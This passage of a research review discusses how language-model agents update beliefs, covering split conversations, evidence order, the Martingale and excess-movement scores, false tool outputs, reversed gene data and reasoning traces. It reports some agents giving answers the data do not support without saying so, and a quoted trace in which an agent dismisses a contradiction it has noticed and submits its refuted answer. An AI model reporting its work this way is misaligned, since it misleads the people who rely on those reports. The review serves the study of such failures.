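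The two readings may be compatible. A doctor who gives PANS a probability of 30% can rank it above nine less likely diagnoses and still call herself sceptical. A label can also hide gradual change, since someone whose belief rises from 10% to 40% might be "sceptical" throughout. Asking for probabilities would have shown whether the belief was changing slowly or not at all.

The bulletin shifted the views of every doctor except the neurologist. Most other attempts to change the doctors' assumptions had little effect, until the researchers supplied an invented Academy article saying that infections can trigger such symptoms. Moore and colleagues suggest that the agents respond to a source's authority as well as its content. Responding to authority isn't always a mistake, but the announcement of a research focus is weak evidence about whether an infection caused this girl's illness.

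### The same task in one message or several

A more controlled way to study early conclusions is to give a model the same information either all at once or in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, testing 15 models on 600 tasks in programming, mathematics, writing and other areas, with more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready, then supplies the other facts one per message. A model that has been told the rate and the target but not about the melting might answer three hours. Once the user mentions the melting, the answer should change to five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

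Splitting the tasks across several messages reduced scores by 39% on average. Putting the same pieces into a single message as a list kept scores at 95% of their original level, so the rewording was not the main cause. In mathematics and programming, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. Every model scored lower when it answered early. Answering early may lower scores, but models may also answer too soon on tasks they would have failed anyway.

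Later answers also grew longer as old assumptions stayed in them. Even among programs that worked, those from split conversations were 27% longer. The extra length looks like accumulation, similar to the leftovers that Lin and colleagues found in code after a clarification.

Two further comparisons isolate the effect of the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message, but 76.6 when the user went through the split conversation first and then restated all the pieces in a final message. For GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 84.4 to 66.5. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the loss of 14 to 18 points came from the earlier conversation.

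Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy dropped by up to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found losses from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

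They then tested whether the models' own earlier replies contributed to the loss in score from splitting the task. They replayed each conversation with the user's messages unchanged but replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average loss.

The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped a lot when models had to call software functions (+0.223) but hurt them in programming (−0.133), probably because earlier drafts contain useful work. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies. In a matched comparison, filler of the same length as the original replies worked as well as the single word, so shortening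 the conversation doesn't explain the benefit.

Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. If first impressions were the main problem, replacing an early reply should help much more than replacing a late one, but the correlation between a reply's position and the benefit was only −0.14. Some of the improvements may be due to chance, because when the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

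An agent that searches for documents may also give a wrong answer because it never found the contrary evidence and so had no reason to revise. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question changes what a search system retrieves, even when the pieces together mean the same as the whole.

### The same observations in a different order

A Bayesian reasoner reaches the same final belief from a fixed set of evidence in any order, because each item multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If the odds of a short outage start at 4 to 1, a log with a ratio of 1/18 and a customer's email with a ratio of 3 bring them to 2 to 3, whichever comes first.

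In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested whether language models behave this way. They showed models points from an unknown curve, one at a time, and asked them to predict its height at other positions. Some runs began with the most informative points and others with the least informative, but the full set was the same in every run. For comparison, they gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that combines all the observations into one set of predictions with uncertainties.

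Unlike the Gaussian process, the language models ended in different states depending on the order of the data points. The models' confidence, measured by the probability they gave to the digits of their own answers, first fell and then recovered. When uninformative points came first, confidence fell later, so the models stayed confident in a poorly supported guess for longer. We would expect this if an early hypothesis persists until something forces a reconsideration.

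A temporary loss of confidence can be rational. For example, a reasoner who had assumed a straight line should become less sure after seeing a point far from it. The kind of Gaussian process used here cannot show this effect, because its uncertainty depends on which inputs were measured, not on how surprising the measured values are. The dependence on order is therefore better evidence of a fault than the temporary loss of confidence.

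Lei and Cooper also inserted a false point that contradicted the rest. Accuracy fell abruptly, and models recovered least when the false point came late and few correct points followed it. In this case the earlier evidence was right, and the models moved too far from it. They answered without writing out any reasoning, so an agent that can think before responding might handle the false point better.

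### The Martingale score

Measuring whether beliefs move too much or too little is difficult when nobody knows the correct belief. One solution uses a property of Bayesian reasoning that holds even then, which is that a reasoner should not be able to predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If an agent expects tomorrow's evidence to raise its confidence from 60% to 70%, it already has reason to be more confident today. In symbols, with b for a belief and Δb for its next change:

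E[Δb | b] = 0

In the outage example, an agent that is 80% sure the outage was short expects to find the 47-minute entry with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22. Finding it would lower the belief to about 18%, and not finding it would raise the belief to about 97%. The probability-weighted average is 0.22 × 0.182 + 0.78 × 0.974 ≈ 0.80, the same as the starting belief, because the larger fall is less likely than the smaller rise.

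He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measure. They take many beliefs, note how each one changes, and fit a straight line to the changes:

Δb = M × b + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale score. A positive value means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative value means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise. The following invented example has four beliefs that average 50%.

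| Belief before | After, if views harden | After, if views fall back | After, if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 32% | 20% |
| 40% | 38% | 44% | 40% |
| 60% | 62% | 56% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% | 68% | 80% |
| Martingale score | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

To calculate the first score, multiply each change by the belief's distance from the average, and add up the results:

(−0.06 × −0.3) + (−0.02 × −0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) + (0.06 × 0.3) = 0.04

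Then divide by the sum of the squared distances, 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, which gives 0.2.

The last column shows a serious limitation of the score. An agent that never changes its mind, whatever the evidence, gets a perfect score of zero, because entrenchment here means that beliefs harden, not that an agent simply keeps its first answer. Studying revision with this score therefore also requires checking how far beliefs move when strong contrary evidence arrives.

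He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions from the internet forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. GPT-4o estimated the models' belief at each stage from their reasoning. The score was positive in 51 of 54 setups in which a model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, a belief of 80% gains five percentage points more per reasoning step than a belief of 30%. Forecasts tended to be less accurate in setups with scores further from zero.

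### Excess movement

A second measure, which the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed, compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. A reasoner who keeps changing its mind should be getting closer to certainty. For a set of options with probabilities π:

- Movement, m, is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities.
- Uncertainty, u, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It is zero when one option has all the probability.
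- Uncertainty reduction, r, is the uncertainty before minus the uncertainty after.
- Excess movement, Z, is the average of m minus the average of r.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the database caused an outage, and conclusive evidence then arrives. Whether or not the agent was right, its uncertainty falls from 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 to zero, so r = 0.18. The movement is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the agent was right and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it was wrong. An agent whose 90% beliefs are right nine times in ten therefore has an average movement of (9 × 0.02 + 1.62) / 10 = 0.18, which equals r, so its excess movement is zero, as it should be.

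Suppose an agent goes from 50% to 90% on a weak hint, then back to 50% on another. Each step has a movement of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, but the agent ends as uncertain as it began. Its excess movement is therefore 0.32 per step, a sign of overreaction. An agent that never changes its estimate also scores zero on this measure.

### Chemistry campaigns

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to models that received new data in every round and found the opposite of entrenchment.

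The models had to find the best combination of components within a limited number of experiments. In one dataset, a chemical reaction had 1,728 possible combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature, and the model chose five in each of ten rounds. The researchers simulated the experiments by looking up each result in published measurements. The seven datasets covered reactions, proteins, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts. The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7.

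Each problem had three versions, which varied how much prior knowledge the models could use. One gave the real chemical names and properties. Another kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third disguised the whole problem as a choice among things like cars, trees and animals.

The researchers used a separate model, GPT-5-mini, to estimate from the reasoning in each round the probability that each component belonged to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments the tested model chose. The two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 reasoning records. The researchers excluded metal catalysts from this analysis because the models' hypotheses about mixtures were too broad to measure.

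Excess movement was positive and the Martingale score was negative in all three versions and at every step. Beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in the average later one. Akke and colleagues conclude that the first results overwrote most of the models' prior beliefs, and that the models overreact to data rather than entrench their existing beliefs.

A large first update alone would not show overreaction, since the first results often teach the most. The conclusion depends on the signs of the two scores, which measurement errors can distort. If GPT-5-mini reads a belief of 60% as 70%, the next reading will probably be lower even if the model's view hasn't changed. With noise of variance σ², a perfectly rational agent would get a Martingale score of about:

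−σ² / (variance of the true beliefs + σ²)

If the noise has a variance of 0.01 and the beliefs have a variance of 0.04, that is −0.2. Noise also inflates excess movement, so both errors make a rational agent appear to overreact.

Akke and colleagues corrected for this. For the Martingale score, they use the belief one step earlier to predict the change, because its reading error is separate from the errors that enter the change itself:

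corrected M = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

For excess movement, they estimate the noise from how strongly consecutive changes reverse each other, then subtract it. In 300 simulated campaigns with a rational agent and noisy readings, the corrections changed the Martingale score from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. The overreaction they report in the language models was measured after these corrections. However, the corrections assume that errors in successive rounds are unrelated, and they would not remove a consistent tendency to overstate the model's confidence.

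Overconfidence in the models could also produce these results. If the earlier agent that is 90% sure about the database is right only six times in ten, its average movement is (6 × 0.02 + 4 × 1.62) / 10 = 0.66, and its excess movement is 0.48. The excess comes from its original overconfidence, since it responds perfectly to conclusive evidence. Akke and colleagues did find signs of overconfidence, either in the models or in GPT-5-mini's readings of them. Their results are strong evidence against hardening, but they can't fully separate overreaction to new data from initial overconfidence.

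### How an early view can survive without entrenchment

The same models kept choosing experiments close to those they had already tried, more than any statistical strategy except one that changes a single component of the best result so far. The models expressed an intention to explore in 92% of the reasoning records, but when they worked without other tools, this intention had almost no relation to how new or rare their choices were. Adding an instruction to consider every candidate made no difference. Giving them a statistical tool helped somewhat, and hiding the list of past results while keeping the tool helped more.

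A model that tests only familiar combinations may never get the result that would contradict its conclusion. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, for instance, consistently avoided the best ligand for one reaction. A low estimate of that ligand could go uncorrected for an entire campaign, even if the models never disregarded any evidence. Wason's participants had the same problem with their number triples. ClawArena and DeReLab cannot detect this problem because they give the agent the contrary evidence.

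### Why the results differ

The two Martingale studies disagree partly about what counts as an update. He and colleagues measured how beliefs changed as a model continued to reason, and acknowledge that they did not test responses to new outside evidence. A model can keep producing arguments for its first view without reading anything new. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions from opposing positions, the score was negative in 12 of 18 setups, but not significantly in any of them. Noise in the readings cannot explain the disagreement, because noise lowers the score and He and colleagues found positive scores without correcting for it.

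The medical case did include new evidence, so the influence of its early notes needs another explanation. The most plausible one is that the doctors could read a conclusion somebody had already written. In the chemistry campaigns, each prompt gave the background and the results so far, and the model could work out a new view from those. The doctors also read assessments and diagnosis codes, which they could simply repeat. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that models switched answers far more often when their first answer was hidden. Li and colleagues turned some failures into successes by blanking out old replies, which also supports this explanation, though the same change turned some successes into failures.

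Whether an early conclusion persists may also depend on who wrote it. A neurologist's note is an expert opinion, so a later doctor has some reason to give it weight even without seeing the evidence behind it. A model's own guess about a ligand doesn't have that authority. ClawArena's planted early accounts are more like the neurologist's note, because most of them come from other people.

The evidence is mixed on whether the difference arises because one task used prose and the other used numbers. A poor yield may be harder to explain away than an awkward fact in a written account. Overreaction was just as common when the researchers disguised the chemistry, so the meaning of the words was not the deciding factor. But the results were numerical in all three versions, so the experiments did not compare numbers with prose. Lei and Cooper's observations were also numerical, and their order still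 affected the models' final conclusions.

Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured beliefs. A doctor choosing from a few labels can change its belief a lot and still pick the same label, while probabilities for every component show small changes. Lei and Cooper found that, with the same data, asking for predictions one at a time produced different beliefs than asking for them all together.

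The strength of the evidence also differed. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people revised their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. Five yields out of 1,728 possible combinations are weak evidence about which ligand is best. The monitoring log, with a likelihood ratio of 18 to 1, is much stronger evidence, so a model could overreact to the yields and still give the log too little weight.

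## Experiments that alter the evidence behind an answer

The medical case and the chemistry campaigns differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one piece of evidence, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent's conclusion changes to match. In the outage case, a researcher could run the agent once with a log that shows 47 minutes and once with an otherwise identical log that shows 12. If the agent reports 47 both times, it didn't get its answer from the log.

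A single run can't show whether an agent would respond differently to different evidence, however carefully one reads the trace. Zhang and Li (2026) prove this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* For any run, one can construct a second agent that takes the same steps and gives the same answer on the original data but responds differently when the data change. A grader who sees only the original run must give both agents the same mark.

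SWE-Shift, the coding test with paired continuations, changes the agent's environment. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) keeps the environment fixed and changes only the information the agent receives about it, which can be current, out of date or missing. This second design is closer to what logicians call belief revision, which means changing beliefs about facts that stay the same.

### One false tool result

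*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* applies this method to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The agents alternate between reasoning in writing and calling tools. The researchers took runs that had ended in a correct answer, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue without altering any later results. They used six kinds of alteration, including ones that left the evidence missing, irrelevant, or fluent but wrong.

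The evidence was altered in 3,175 runs across three models, and 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged still ended in the correct answer. The agent reached that answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong in 54.8% of runs. If both figures are shares of the same judged runs, the agent both answered correctly and acknowledged the error in 32.7%. Recovery depended most on the model, with rates of 94% to 98% for gpt-4.1 and 71% to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

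These rates depend on the later tool results being accurate. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) also used HotpotQA in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, and varied how long the false evidence lasted. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B and measure, from 0 to 100, how much the wording of its answers overlaps with that of the correct answers.

| What the agent's searches returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Faithful results throughout | 44.8 |
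| One misleading page, then faithful results | 39.1 |
| No evidence at all | 22.3 |
| Misleading pages on related topics throughout | 9.5 |
| Shuffled, off-target paragraphs throughout | 4.7 |

One false page lowered the agent's score by 5.7 points, while persistent false evidence lowered it below the score with no evidence. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with faithful results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with shuffled paragraphs. It could evidently answer many of these questions from memory, so some of gpt-4.1's recoveries may also have come from memory rather than from the searches that returned unaltered results. The score of 2.8 doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o believed the wrong paragraphs, because it used 7.81 of its eight permitted steps on average and may often have kept searching until it ran out.

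### Whether silent recovery counts as revision

Suppose an experimenter alters a log to show a four-minute outage, a later query shows 47 minutes, and the agent answers "47" without comment. This silent recovery could be a revision, but the agent may never have accepted the four-minute figure, or may still be relying on it elsewhere.

Two questions would separate these cases. Right after the altered result, the researchers could ask a copy of the agent how long the outage lasted, to see whether it had accepted the false figure. At the end, they could ask about something else that depends on the duration, such as the refund. Without those checks, when an agent recovers silently, the researchers know only that it answered correctly.

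An agent can acknowledge contrary evidence without revising its conclusion. When the evidence was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B often sounded more doubtful, but Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that more hedging in its first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. Acknowledgement still matters, because if an agent doesn't mention that a tool returned something false, whoever reads its report won't know and may trust the tool next time.

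### Why agents miss fluent false evidence

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found that agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually failed to notice when fluent evidence was wrong. An empty result or an error message shows that something went wrong, but an agent can detect a well-formed false result only by comparing it with something else, and nothing prompts it to do so.

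*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with matched cases from online shopping systems. Each agent took over a task partway through, with a history that contained a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an open failure at the same point. In one example of a wrong value, a profile tool lists a user's interest as "blockchain", although the user mostly watches videos about local football and only one video mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The study used 167 sets of matched cases to test ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The table gives the range across models.

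| Value in the agent's history | Noticed a problem | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 72–83% |
| Open failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21–34% | 28–40% |

An agent counted as noticing only if it explicitly identified the anomaly and did something about it, so these rates exclude agents that rechecked the value without saying anything was wrong.

Agents noticed shifted numbers in 34% of runs, but noticed categories that were too broad or too narrow in only 10%. The researchers suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context. For example, "blockchain" looks like an ordinary interest unless it is compared with what the user watches.

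Noticing the wrong value also didn't guarantee success. Among runs in which the agent noticed it, 66% succeeded if the agent called the original tool again and 39% if it didn't. Agents could always get the correct value by calling the tool again, because the false value existed only in the history. Yet some agents obtained usable evidence and then misused it. One retrieved two topics and merged them when it was supposed to choose between them.

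Warning agents that tools can fail has had mixed results. Zhang, Lin and colleagues told three models to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors, but success rates rose much less for two of them and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. In *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), agents recovered about 37% less often from well-formed false results than from obvious failures. A warning helped some of these agents a great deal. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with a one-off false result from 6.75% to 43.25%, compared with about 70% when there were no faults.

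### Withdrawing and reversing scientific data

Zhang and Li changed the data that a whole answer rests on. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published studies of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, a statistic chosen in advance identifies the answer the data support. The researchers made three versions of the files. In one they shuffled the data without affecting that answer, in another they removed the evidence, and in the third they reversed it so that a different option became correct. They then recalculated the statistic on every file. They also had to strip out hidden clues, because during development one agent discovered a swap from an old filename stored inside a compressed file.

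One question is which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a human hamstring tendon. The textbook answer is PECAM1. The table shows the results of 16 runs by six agents.

| Version of the data | Answer the data support | Answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 runs |
| Cells and genes shuffled | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1 in all 16, with 3 reporting that the data couldn't decide |
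| PECAM1 and PAX7 values swapped | PAX7 | PAX7 in 5, PECAM1 in 11 |

After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

The six agents were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code; GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra in Codex CLI; and Sonnet 5 in Biomni, a biomedical agent. Across all 18 questions, the three Claude Code agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The two GPT agents behaved similarly. Shuffling the data changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so the edits themselves weren't confusing the agents.

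When the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. In AGM terms, removing evidence calls for contraction, but the agents could not do this because they had to choose an option. A person forced to guess would also pick PECAM1. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence, 6% with reversed evidence and none with the original data. Much of the apparent failure to respond to withdrawal was therefore due to the answer format. The reversal results are harder to explain this way, because the correct new answer was always on the list.

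The researchers combine the results in a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for a question only if it does all of the following:

- gives the correct answer on the original data
- changes its answer, or reports that the data are insufficient, when the evidence is gone
- switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed

The Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. They had scored 83% without seeing any data. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the six agents (87%) and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy (56%), partly because it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying why. If agents get credit for responding to a withdrawal only when they report the missing evidence, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%.

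Every version was a fresh run, so no agent saw the original data and then the reversed data. The conclusion under test came from the model's training, not from earlier steps in the same task. The experiment shows how often agents let data override what they already believe, which is only part of what happens when an agent rechecks its own report against a new log.

### When distrusting the data is reasonable

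A scientist who finds a muscle stem-cell gene active in blood-vessel cells, and the blood-vessel gene missing there, might well suspect a labelling mistake. Strong earlier grounds can outweigh a contrary item, as with the payment records in the outage example. In another question, Zhang and Li moved the readings for RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, to cone cells. Sonnet 5 correctly decided that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and it answered "rods" from known biology.

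Zhang and Li accept that such distrust can be reasonable but argue that it doesn't explain most of their results. Their best evidence is that in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, although an agent with grounds to overrule the data should say so. However, the agent claimed that the data fully supported its answer in only 13% of these runs, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. Many agents apparently noticed that something didn't fit without reporting what it was.

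They also point out that agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). Of the seven questions of this kind, the Claude agents followed the reversed data in every run on four, in 67% of runs on one and in none on the other two. The question at 67% and one of the two at zero allow a second valid analysis. Excluding them raises the average to 80%, which is more favourable to the defence but rests on only five questions.

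In a further experiment on ten questions, the researchers replaced gene names with meaningless codes. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while their accuracy with the original data barely changed. They followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So the agents could do the analysis, but their knowledge of the genes had sometimes kept them from following its result. However, hiding the names removes any reason to find the data suspicious. Without the names, a careful scientist would also follow the reversed data more often, so the experiment can't show whether the agents' earlier resistance was justified.

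A better test would reverse the data and make clear that the reversal isn't an error, for example by noting that the samples come from a mutant strain in which the usual pattern is known to change. Suspecting an error would then not justify an agent in still giving the textbook answer.

The benchmark's own scoring rewards agents for ignoring changed data, because it always compares their answers with the original one. Nearly nine times in ten, a run that followed reversed data scored lower than one that didn't. A language model judge did no better until the researchers told it that matching the reference answer was not enough.

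### Tool evidence and strong prior beliefs

Sticking to a prior belief is sometimes the right response. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to questions with known answers before and after the models used Python or Wikipedia. Tools helped when the model had initially given the right answer a low probability, and tended to hurt when that probability was already high.

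The researchers model the change as an average of two beliefs. They work in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Let η be the log-odds of the right answer before the tool, ν the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and λ the authority the model gives the tool, from 0 to 1:

new log-odds = η + λ(ν − η)

Suppose the tool's evidence supports the right answer at 70% and λ is 0.5. A model that began at 30% rises to 50%, while one that began at 99% falls to about 94%. If the model was already more confident in the right answer than the tool's evidence warrants, any authority above zero lowers that confidence. Under Bayes's rule, by contrast, new and independent evidence that favours the right answer can only raise its probability, however weak the evidence is. A model that averages treats the tool's result as a competing estimate instead of as additional evidence.

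In the main experiment, which used Qwen3-Coder-30B, the researchers split cases by whether the model's prior support for the right answer exceeded their estimate of the tool's support.

| Stronger support for the right answer | Right answer became wrong | Average change in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prior belief | 15.2% | −0.113 |
| The tool's evidence, or equal | 0.5% | +0.228 |

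Part of this contrast results from the starting beliefs themselves. A model that starts at 99% has almost no room to rise, and one that starts with the wrong answer can't lose a right one. To allow for this, the researchers kept the starting beliefs and shuffled the sizes of the changes among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. In the shuffled data, the probability of the right answer dropped from above 50% to below it in 10.2% of the strong-prior cases, compared with 15.3% in the actual data. About two-thirds of the effect could therefore arise without any special weakness in strong beliefs, but the remainder is statistically significant.

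This can happen even when the tool is right. On a question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85, the model had given 99% to the correct option, that both 98,770 and an equivalent formula were right. Python confirmed that the two were equal. The model then switched to the option with only the number and gave that 99%.

How the evidence is presented matters too. Zhao and colleagues took clues that had misled models and inserted the same words into different prompts. Averaged over three models, the clue overturned a right answer in 49.8% of cases when the prompt presented it as a tool result, 69.2% when the prompt invited the model to reflect, and 19.1% when the prompt presented it as a tool result but limited its authority. A model that judged the clue on content alone would have responded the same way to each prompt.

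Wrong tool results have a similar effect on agents that answer questions about images. In *ToolGate* (2026), a false result turned a right answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%.

These results need not contradict the finding that agents keep textbook biology in the face of reversed data, because the experiments reward opposite behaviour. An agent that never changed its mind would make no harmful changes in Zhao and colleagues' test but would score zero on evidence-grounded accuracy. A revision rate should therefore be measured on cases in which the new evidence should change the answer as well as cases in which it shouldn't.

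### Predicting, verifying and updating

One remedy makes the agent compare what it expected with what it found. *Seeing Isn't Believing* developed this remedy for agents that do household and science tasks in text-based simulations. These agents sometimes overlook information they have just read. For example, an agent looking for a knife reads that one is on the table, then searches a drawer.

The researchers collected 100 such cases and asked the agent yes/no questions about the overlooked fact at different points. Before acting, the agent leaned toward neither answer. After acting but before seeing the result, it had a fairly strong but wrong expectation, and on average it was still wrong after reading the result. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the agent's history, its beliefs became correct and it completed more of the tasks. This is good evidence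 that the wrong belief was causing the failures, because the rest of the history stayed the same.

The procedure, called Estimate-Verify-Update, adds three written steps before each action:

1. The agent states what it expected its last action to reveal, such as whether there is a knife on coffee table 2.
2. It compares this with the actual observation, which lists a knife among the objects there.
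3. It rewrites a short summary of its beliefs, which now records where the knife is, and uses this in place of the full history.

The agent already has the new observation in its input when it writes its "estimate", so the estimate is not a true forecast. The comparison still makes a mismatch harder to overlook.

Adding the procedure to the prompts of DeepSeek V3.2 raised success rates by an average of 3.28 percentage points across three benchmarks. Training two small Qwen models to use it gave an average gain of 10.37 points over ordinary training. Gains were larger on unfamiliar tasks (9.21 points) than on familiar ones (6.8). The benefit from prompting was smallest for agents that already reasoned before each action, at 0.7 to 3.1 points.

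Extra thinking alone doesn't seem to account for the improvement. On unfamiliar tasks from the household benchmark ALFWorld, agents that followed the procedure succeeded 49.8% of the time. Agents told to reflect repeatedly succeeded 46.3% of the time, even though they wrote slightly more. The difference is small, though, and comes from one model. Repeating the yes/no questions about the overlooked facts gives stronger support. With the procedure, the trained agents' beliefs moved from wrong to right on average, mostly at the update step.

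An agent following the procedure resolves every mismatch in favour of the observation. This works in these simulations because the descriptions of the surroundings are accurate. With the shopping tools, the same agent would record "blockchain" as the football fan's interest, unless it also responded to the mismatch by calling the profile tool again.

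## What agents' working records show about ignored evidence

Testing an agent by altering its evidence requires running it again, but most agents run only once, on unaltered data. Researchers can still read the trace from that run to see whether the agent mentioned a result, drew a conclusion from it, or withdrew a claim that the result contradicted.

Ríos-García and colleagues (April 2026) used traces in this way to study agents doing scientific work. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, with tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution and operating an atomic force microscope. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, in one of two simple frameworks. The researchers analyzed the reasoning in only about 620 traces, all from the framework that makes an agent write down its thinking between tool calls.

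### Turning a trace into a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces in two passes. In the first, it marked hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements (interpretations of a result) and commitments, where an agent has settled on an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support. Every tool output counted as evidence. In the second pass, it connected these items with arrows. The outage case could produce all six kinds:

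| Arrow | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A hypothesis or judgement to a test | The agent opens the log to check the four-minute figure |
| Observes | A test to evidence | The log shows 47 minutes |
| Informs | Evidence to a judgement, among others | The agent notes that the outage was long |
| Contradicts | Evidence or a judgement to a hypothesis | The log conflicts with four minutes |
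| Competes with | Two hypotheses | A long outage, or an alarm left open by mistake |
| Updates to | An old hypothesis to its replacement | Four minutes becomes 47 |

A program then searched the graphs for patterns. It counted evidence as ignored if the agent collected it but never used it, and a belief as fixed if the trace had no "updates to" arrow. It counted revision after refutation only if evidence led the agent to a new hypothesis. An agent that reported both figures for the outage would probably show a fourth pattern, a contradiction without repair.

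One published trace with this fourth pattern comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trying to identify a compound from its NMR spectrum. The size of each signal in the spectrum depends on how many hydrogen atoms produced it. The agent hypothesized that the compound was an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group has two equivalent CH₃ groups, so it should give a signal from six hydrogens. The agent's simulated spectrum of its candidate had this signal, but the real sample had only three hydrogens at that position.

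The agent noticed the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." In the graph, the simulated spectrum informs this judgement, which contradicts the isopropyl ester hypothesis. An arrow should then lead to a new hypothesis, but the agent never proposed one. Two messages later it wrote that "simulations are approximations and can have errors" and submitted the isopropyl ester.

The number of hydrogens follows from the proposed structure itself, so the simulation's tendency to put signals in slightly the wrong place doesn't excuse the mismatch here. The agent also cited a signal split into four lines as key evidence, although that signal counts against its answer. A hydrogen next to a single CH₃ group produces four lines, while the one in an isopropyl group is next to two CH₃ groups and produces seven.

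### What the 26% counts

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and never updated a hypothesis in 71%. Revision after refutation appeared in 26% of traces, which is different from the share of refutations that led an agent to revise its conclusion. Two descriptions of the result can be read as giving the latter. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents used contradictory evidence successfully only 26% of the time, and Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, refer to about a quarter of "cases".

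The denominator is all the annotated traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. A trace in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and every test confirmed it would lower the 26%, even though the agent had no reason to revise. The breakdown by model gives some idea of how a better denominator would change the result. Its figures are percentages of traces, averaged across the scientific environments.

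| Model | Ignored evidence | Never updated a hypothesis | Revised after refutation | Left a contradiction unrepaired |
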